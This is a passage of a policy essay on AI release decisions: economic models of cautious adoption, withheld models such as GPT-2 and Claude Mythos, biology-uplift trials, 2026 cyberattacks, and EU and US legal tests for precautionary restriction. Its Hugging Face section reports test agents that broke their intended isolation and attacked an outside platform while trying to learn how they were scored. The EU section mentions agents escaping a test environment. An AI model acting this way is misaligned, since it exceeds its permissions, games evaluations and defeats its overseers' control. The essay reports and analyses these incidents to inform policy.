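Economists have also asked how quickly a whole society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate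 falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up once people are fairly sure it is safe. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8% a year.

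Acemoglu and Lensman find that people should adopt a better technology more slowly, partly because they assume that potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Also, when the long-run gains are enormous, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to temporarily keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries while letting others use it.

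The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. If a disaster took two years on average to appear instead of 20, people would learn ten times as fast. The calculation also works only if the new technology improves by less than 4% a year, the rate at which Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future, and many people in the AI debate expect much faster growth. Most importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

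Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 1 a year but has a 15% chance of also causing damage of 10 a year. Using it for one year is worth −0.5 on average. But if that year reveals whether the system is harmful, and people can stop using it if it is, the second year is worth 0.85 on average. The total is 0.35, so the system is worth trying despite the expected loss in the first year. If people couldn't stop, the total would be −1.

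Gans compares learning from use with learning in a laboratory, and asks how the chance to learn changes how fast a technology should be adopted in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more.

| How people learn | If they can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
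| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

This is a good argument for releasing a model on a company's servers before publishing its weights, since people can learn from use while the company can still withdraw it. Some harms are hard to find any other way. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial but changes how people behave once everyone uses it. A trial can also make AI look worse than it is. In schools, for example, it might show that AI makes students less motivated but miss the later benefits of personal tutoring.

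Releasing a model to learn from its use is much less attractive when the harm could be a sudden catastrophe. Gans assumes that damage grows in proportion to use and that a small trial can reveal it. A trial could well reveal that a model helps fraudsters, but if people might lose control of the model, the first clear sign of that might come too late for anyone to stop it.

Businesses face a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that faster AI progress can lead a firm to postpone full deployment because a better system is coming. However, what the firm would learn from everyday use can outweigh the benefit of waiting.

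### When the developer knows more than the government

A company usually learns about its model before any regulator does, and has little reason to share bad news. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study what a regulator can do when it doesn't even know what the company might learn or how fast. They assume that development is irreversible and that, given the same evidence, the company always wants to take development at least as far as the regulator does.

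For example, suppose the company and society each gain 10 if a model is safe, but the company loses 10 and society loses 100 if it is harmful. The company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, but society should stop once the chance exceeds about 9%. If the company stops voluntarily, the regulator can be confident that stopping is right. If it continues, the regulator knows only that the company puts the chance below 50%.

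Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fixed fee and a firm upper limit give the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. Below the limit, the regulator doesn't tax further development, so the company still responds to what it learns. The company must stop at the limit, however optimistic it is. The limit matters most when harm would be sudden and extreme, because each month without harm makes the company slightly more confident, and without a limit it might never stop. The worst case can be arbitrarily bad under a steadily rising tax with no limit.

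A fixed limit would also stop a company that had good evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore recommend that regulators who are also learning adjust the limit as their own beliefs change, without relying on the company's optimism. In later work, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) reach a similar result for a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, when people learn both from using it and from the passage of time. Like maximin, these rules protect against the worst case but can give up large benefits in ordinary cases. The regulator also needs enough expertise to know when to raise the limit.

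### Could governments lose the ability to restrict AI?

Everything so far has treated release as the irreversible choice. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that doing nothing can be irreversible too, because governments may later want to restrain AI development and find that they can't. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

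| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | AI chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which a government can find and monitor, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also cannot reliably confirm that a company has deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

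Training is also becoming easier to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long governments have, and Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return. He concludes that governments should act early by tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor how people use chips, making developers report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China.

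He is right that a government can lose options by waiting. But if nobody can identify the point of no return, the same argument for acting now will apply every year, including after that point has passed. The option to restrain AI is also valuable only if governments might learn something that would persuade them to use it, and could then agree to do so.

Barnett describes the costs of his proposals as relatively small. That seems fair for reporting rules and diplomacy, but he also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering these buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres. This would make the chips easier to track, but it would also make small firms and universities more dependent on a few large companies.

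A halt would have far greater drawbacks than keeping one possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett also co-wrote, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Anyone with more computing power than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some AI research and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI and that the treaty could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the current course carries a greater risk of it.

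### Could a temporary restriction become permanent?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its account of option value that a policy's costs can be irreversible, like the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a company may spend heavily on equipment that has no other use. A restriction can also last longer than intended. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, because early choices shape later ones. They blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Their other main example is a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

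These examples don't show how often temporary restrictions become permanent, and Winter and Bullock offer no figures, but even a small chance of permanence matters in the worked example. With a perfect test, a one-year delay is worth 38 if the company may publish a safe model when the year is up. If there is more than about an 8% chance that the government never lets it publish, the delay is worth less than the 35 from publishing now. An expiry date reduces this risk only if the government doesn't keep renewing the restriction.

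Some people also gain from restrictions and have a reason to defend them. If only a few companies are allowed to offer the most capable models, they face less competition, and they may more easily pay for licences and tests than newcomers. Commey warns that controlled access can concentrate power in the company that provides it, reveal users' questions to that company, and exclude people who can't pay or don't qualify. The proposed treaty would concentrate power in governments, since the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs it.

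Winter and Bullock would rather prepare to regulate than restrict AI now. They want governments to hire experts, collect information and write flexible legal powers in advance, and they would spend almost unlimited public money on this because it hardly slows innovation. They share Barnett's aim of keeping options open, but worry much more about the options that early restrictions would close. Their approach suits dangers that build slowly enough for a prepared government to respond. It is weaker against a dangerous model whose weights are already public, because even the best-prepared agency couldn't recall them. New legal powers may also be as hard to remove as the restrictions Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

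## What happened when AI models were withheld as a precaution?

Since 2019, AI companies have several times held back a model, or released it with unusually strict safeguards, to prevent a harm that had not yet happened. Limiting access keeps some people from using a model at all, while a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, restricts what everyone can use it for.

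| Model | Feared harm | Limit on access | Length of the limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Mass-produced fake news and spam | Public got only smaller versions | Nine months | OpenAI published the weights |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Help with making weapons, above all biological ones | None | – | Public from launch, with safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Help with making biological weapons | None | – | Available from launch, with safeguards |
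| Claude Mythos (2026) | Large-scale hacking | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks until a public version | Public version has safeguards; the less restricted one is still limited |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Hacking | Vetted security experts | 13 days | Public |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | Hacking | Selected security teams | 13 days | Open to paying users |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It based this fear on the quality of the model's writing, not on any known misuse. It released three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November.

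By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), described a survey in which readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version. The delay had already stopped keeping a model of the full version's size from the public in August, when two graduate students at Brown University published one they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

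The fear was reasonable for language models in general but premature for GPT-2. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, though nobody has systematic data on how often. OpenAI used part of the nine months to build a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, but fraudsters soon had access to much better models.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

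In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public under stricter rules than any of its earlier models. It feared that the model could help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule out the possibility as it had for earlier models. It added filters for a narrow set of dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

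OpenAI did much the same in July for ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as if it could. This raised the rating to "high", which forecasters at the start of the year had given a 30% chance of happening.

Neither company restricted access to its model because of this danger, so most customers lost very little. But unlike a staged release, these safeguards have no natural end date, and Anthropic has carried similar ones over to its newer models. They can also block far more than necessary. According to IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, Anthropic's filters diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after an update in August 2026. If the new setting is right, most of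 the earlier diversions were unnecessary.

### Do AI models help novices with biology?

Researchers have run controlled trials to test whether the fear behind these safeguards is justified. Some participants get an AI model and the internet, others get only the internet, and independent judges compare the results.

The early trials found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In 2024 OpenAI gave tasks about creating biological threats to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same year, RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model.

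Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4 found a larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The groups were small, but the size of the gap helps explain why Anthropic would not rule out the danger.

Turning a written plan into a working weapon is still hard. In the most informative trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting a series of tasks related to work with viruses. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI models (about four people) and 6.6% of those with the internet alone (about five). These numbers are so small that they provide almost no evidence about which group was more likely to finish.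 The AI group did somewhat better on four out of five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Together, the trials suggest that models from 2025 helped novices much more with written tasks than with hands-on work. This weakens the case for having withheld those models entirely. It weakens the case for the filters less, since they place little burden on most users. The trials provide no direct evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people who already have laboratory training.

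### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company feared that the model would make it much cheaper and easier to break into flawed software. The harm was still hypothetical, but the evidence was stronger than it had been for GPT-2 because the model had already demonstrated the dangerous skill. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

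About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before criminals had a similar tool. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic released a public version sooner than its own statements had suggested. On 22 May, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Eighteen days later the company released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5 but with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 automatically passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards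 in the month before the launch, so the May statement may have been true at the time. Even so, the release shows that a company's judgment that a model is too dangerous to release can change within weeks.

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

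Anthropic has continued to divide access this way. In November it released Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security and life-science organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public got most of the model's abilities after nine weeks, but eight months later the unfiltered hacking skills are still available only by application.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

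Google followed a similar plan in the autumn, but much faster. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon and limited access to vetted cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that security specialists feared attacks on banks, hospitals and government systems. Google pointed to Argon's ability to find and fix critical software flaws. It gave the US government early access and said it would collect testers' feedback before a wider release.

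Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, opened the model to businesses, scientists and consumers. Google then repeated the process with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Selected security teams received it on 28 October, and paying developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan received it 13 days later, on 10 November. Price now keeps most people from using Carbon. AI Ultra starts at $100 a month in the United States, and Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, noted that Google gave no date for cheaper plans.

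Thirteen days is very little time to repair software. By Anthropic's figures, the serious flaws that Mythos found took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the patches. A team that found a flaw on Argon's first day would probably still have been working on it when the model became public. But Google lost little by waiting, so it didn't need much evidence to justify the delay.

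Google also gives some defenders lasting advantages. In Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies get early access to advanced models, and some partners get a specialised security model that others can't use. OpenAI has a comparable scheme. All three companies thus have roughly the same arrangement, with fewer safeguards for people they have vetted than for the public.

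### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Attacks did increase later in the year. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of them are thought to involve AI. The October rate is at least seven times the spring rate, though a change in how firms detect or report breaches could account for part of the increase.

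The British agency found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it did not consider them novel, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Both sides of the argument over withholding models can use this finding. The people who warned about AI-assisted hacking were right that it would grow. But keeping the best model from the public would not have stopped many of these attacks, because the attackers mostly used cheap open-weight models or resold access to closed ones, and their victims had neglected routine precautions.

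The limits on Mythos might have prevented worse attacks. A model that finds unknown flaws in well-maintained software threatens even organisations that follow good practice, but this autumn's attacks mostly did not affect such organisations. That may be because the limits worked, or because criminals did not need such a model while easier victims were available.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two OpenAI employees later said at a security conference that the agents had set up a message board to share information about weaknesses they had found (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way, although OpenAI had meant to isolate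 them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

AI agents can attack an outside organisation that nobody told them to attack, and can cooperate in large numbers to do it. This risk is no longer speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because it can no longer turn out to be zero.

A lasting loss of human control would require several further steps. For instance, the agents would have to keep going after people tried to stop them, and do damage that nobody could repair. Suppose someone had thought there was a 25% chance that agents would ever mount an unauthorised attack like this one, and a 2% chance that such behaviour, if it occurred, would eventually lead to catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 0.5%, and the break-in raises it to 2%. Someone who had already been sure that such attacks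 would happen has no reason to change their estimate. Sceptics should therefore change their estimates more than people who were already worried, and the sceptics in the 2023 study had asked to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

The incident supports access restrictions less than it first seems to, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own test and a ban on public release would have made no difference. A company that withholds a model usually keeps using it, and the danger here came from that use. Better isolation of the test systems would have been the relevant precaution.

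### What defenders did with the time

A restriction gives defenders time until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Another closed model caught up with Mythos within about a month. In early May, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a source told Axios was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI also limited access, so defenders kept their head start. If either company had released its model without safeguards, the other's caution would have achieved little.

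Open-weight models set a firmer limit on how long withholding a model can help. If they trail by four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, they would have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. They accept that a restriction may help in the short run, but warn that governments would need ever stricter controls to make it last, including on open-weight models and on paid access to closed ones.

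In the first weeks, up to 22 May, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly:

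| Step, by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos flagged as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had asked to receive some of the 530 unchecked. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 reports and 97 confirmed patches, or about 6%.

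Anthropic gave reasons to expect improvement. Maintainers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that period still lay ahead. Some patches also go unannounced. But the company acknowledged a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected human checks to confirm that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. Even if it had sent all 530 reports in the six weeks after the April announcement, sending the rest at that pace would take more than nine months, longer than the estimated lead over open-weight models.

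Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, led to more visible repairs in the same period. Companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. So repairs were limited by people's time, and a longer restriction on Mythos would have helped mainly if someone had paid for more of that time. By August, Anthropic had given $4 million to open-source security organisations. That month, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in credits for using its models. Credits help with finding flaws and drafting patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review those patches.

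### Who bore the costs

Much of the burden of the safeguards has fallen on researchers and programmers. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and admitted that a stricter filter added in June flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Biologists and security specialists can apply for fewer limits, but must pass the company's vetting. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which may be a serious obstacle for a hospital or law firm.

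Small organisations were less likely to be among the first 50 partners, although they may need help the most. OpenAI points out that many of the people who protect water supplies, electricity and local government systems have few staff and small budgets. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued against limiting advanced models to a very small number of partners, because criminals will use whatever tools they can get in the meantime. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same customers, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. Anthropic moved towards wider access in August, when it began running Mythos inside its own code-scanning product and said that other companies' security products would soon include it. Users of these products receive warnings or suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack, so this approach, if it works, removes much of the conflict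 between safety and wide access.

Poorer countries probably had the least access. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than fifteen of the world's nearly 200 countries. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country without access still benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, because everyone can install the new version. But nobody will have scanned a tax system that the country's own government wrote, and attackers will eventually have the tools to scan it.

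No one has quantified these losses. Companies publish how many flaws their models find, but not how many projects a filter interrupted or how many applicants they turned away.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2, and the security expert Bruce Schneier made the same charge against Anthropic in June. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. One of his readers replied that without those details Schneier couldn't know that Mythos was no better.

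Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. The programmer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, judged the restriction necessary on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). But Anthropic's count needed correction. When people checked flaws that Mythos had rated as serious, 91% were real and only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

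A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so a company's motive is a poor guide to whether the danger exists. The sacrifice a company makes is somewhat more informative. Anthropic went nine weeks without selling its best model to the public while its competitors sold theirs. A company gives up very little with a 13-day preview and gets a lot of attention, so the preview is weaker evidence that it believes its own warning. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe unrepaired flaws, but until it does, outsiders have to take much of its account on trust.

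### Why success is hard to see

No catastrophic attack with Mythos followed its limited release, and both supporters and critics of the restriction can see this as confirming their view. Suppose a supporter thought that an open release in April would have had a 10% chance of leading to such an attack within nine weeks, and that the restriction cut this to 2%, while a critic thought the chance was zero either way. The supporter gave a 98% chance to nine weeks without an attack and the critic gave it 100%, so the outcome favours the critic by a factor of only 1.02.

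GPT-2 was a better test of whether a withheld model was dangerous than Fable, because OpenAI eventually removed the restriction on GPT-2 completely, while Fable's filters remain in place. Little misuse followed GPT-2's full release, which made it more likely that the full model had never been very dangerous, although nine months of warning might also have helped people prepare.

Researchers could learn more from individual flaws than from the absence of a disaster. If attackers try to exploit a flaw that defenders repaired during the head start, the restriction may have prevented a break-in. But publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was, and Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Some of the attempts would therefore result from the repair. The clearest cases would be attacks on flaws that defenders had fixed but not yet announced,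 since those attackers must have found the flaws on their own. Anthropic has promised to publish much more detail once the patches are in wide use, and a count of these attacks would be more useful than another total of flaws found.

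## How much evidence does the law require before access is restricted?

A company can withhold its own model for any reason, but a government needs legal authority to restrict someone else's. A court may also ask what evidence the government had. How much is enough depends on the country, the measure, and whether a legislature or an agency made the decision.

To compare the standards, suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new model, and a panel of experts estimates a 1% chance that someone will use them to kill a million people within ten years. The government wants to stop publication. No court has decided a case like this, so the conclusions below about this case are analysis rather than settled law.

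### The European test

The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment and don't define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the Commission would apply it, to health as well as the environment. Officials must first identify a possible harm and get as complete a scientific evaluation as the data allow. If the size of the risk is still unclear, they may act without proof of cause and effect. They should also consider the views of a credible minority of scientists.

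Whatever officials then do, the Commission says they should consider milder alternatives, treat comparable cases alike, compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and avoid aiming for zero risk. A precautionary measure is provisional but has no fixed end date. It lasts as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. A restriction could therefore last twenty years if research on losing control of AI were still inconclusive then.

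The European Commission also considered harms that appear only ten or twenty years after exposure. It argued that such risks can be reduced only at the time of exposure, so a distant harm can justify immediate action. That reasoning fits publishing a model's weights better than providing access through a company's servers.

Under the precautionary principle, companies don't normally have to prove that their products are safe. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that consumers usually have to demonstrate the danger, except with products such as medicines and pesticides. Officials may shift the burden of proof to a producer case by case, but they can't do so across all products.

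The EU's Court of First Instance tested these ideas in 2002 in a case brought by the drug company Pfizer. Farmers had long fed animals small doses of antibiotics to speed their growth. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to people, but nobody had proved the link. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, although its doctors didn't yet use the related drugs on people (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban.

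The court upheld the Council's ban anyway. It ruled that authorities don't need conclusive evidence but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" view of a risk. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), there must be some probability of harm, but the release gives no minimum. The Council could also reject its scientists' advice, because deciding how much risk society should accept is a political matter. Segnana notes that the Council then had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice.

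In a companion case, the court let the Council ban another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without a separate scientific opinion on it, because enough was known about similar drugs. The Council had called its ban an interim measure but never lifted it, and from 2006 the EU prohibited the remaining antibiotic growth promoters too.

Under this test, the evidence behind the experts' 1% would matter more than the number. If they had run trials in which novices planned an attack much better with the model than with the internet, a court would probably accept that the risk was real. The companion case might let a regulator rely on trials of similar models. If the 1% came only from a survey of opinions, the company would have a good argument that the figure was conjecture. Either way, a limit on publishing the weights would be easier to defend than a ban on the model, because the company could still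 offer access through its own servers.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The EU's AI Act bases its initial test on how much computation went into training a model, which is easier to check than how dangerous the model is. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The government doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous before these duties apply.

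*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls training computation one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do, and says the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with capability tests. The official text of July 2026 still had the original 2024 threshold.

The threshold measures computing power, which is only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to harm. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled leading American models in early 2025, but it took only about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations to train, according to an estimate in the treaty proposal that Barnett co-wrote. That is well below the threshold. Training also becomes more efficient over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, a model that needed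 $10^{25}$ calculations in August 2024 would have needed only about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ two years later. The Commission can classify such a model individually, but only if it notices the model.

A crude threshold, such as one based on training computation, is easier to justify when crossing it mainly obliges a company to look for dangers. The company can estimate that computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the company pays for some unnecessary tests, but its customers can still use the model.

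The Commission needs more than a computing figure to go further. Article 93 lets it request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, the article requires such a concern only for the milder power. For the stronger one, it requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, though the general rule of proportionality would still apply.

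According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, although the duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

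A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus kept those dates for the models whose dangers are hardest to measure. But it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as job-screening software, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has so far consisted mostly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

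By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and others complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check.

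If the hypothetical model took more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train, the company would have to assess the danger, but the Act would not automatically stop publication. The Commission could ask the company to hold back the weights if an evaluation supported the experts' concern. The Commission would need to finish that evaluation before the company published the weights, because recalling a model does little once strangers have copies.

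### The American test

American law has no general precautionary principle. The closest thing to a leading case on uncertain harm is a 1980 US Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical used in fuels and solvents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies linked benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had not found that 10 parts per million had ever caused a case. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could manage.

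The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices concluded that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk at the existing limit, and that it could not make industry prove safety instead. Three of them added that OSHA had to show such a risk was more likely than not. They did not require scientific certainty and wrote that OSHA did not have to wait for deaths.

"More likely than not" meant OSHA had to show that the risk was probably large enough to count as significant, not that a worker would probably get leukaemia. In the opinion's two examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

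The justices disagreed about how far an agency must rely on numbers. In a separate opinion in the same US Supreme Court case, Justice Powell wrote that if no known method gives a reasonable estimate, an agency may find a significant risk based on the weight of expert opinion. He also thought the costs must not be wholly disproportionate to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist voted against the limit for another reason. He believed Congress, not an agency, had to decide whether to disregard possible future deaths because of the cost of preventing them.

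OSHA issued the same benzene limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. It could estimate the risk because people had worked with benzene for decades and researchers could count who became ill. If a court told an agency to gather similar data on AI catastrophes, the agency would have no exposed workers to study.

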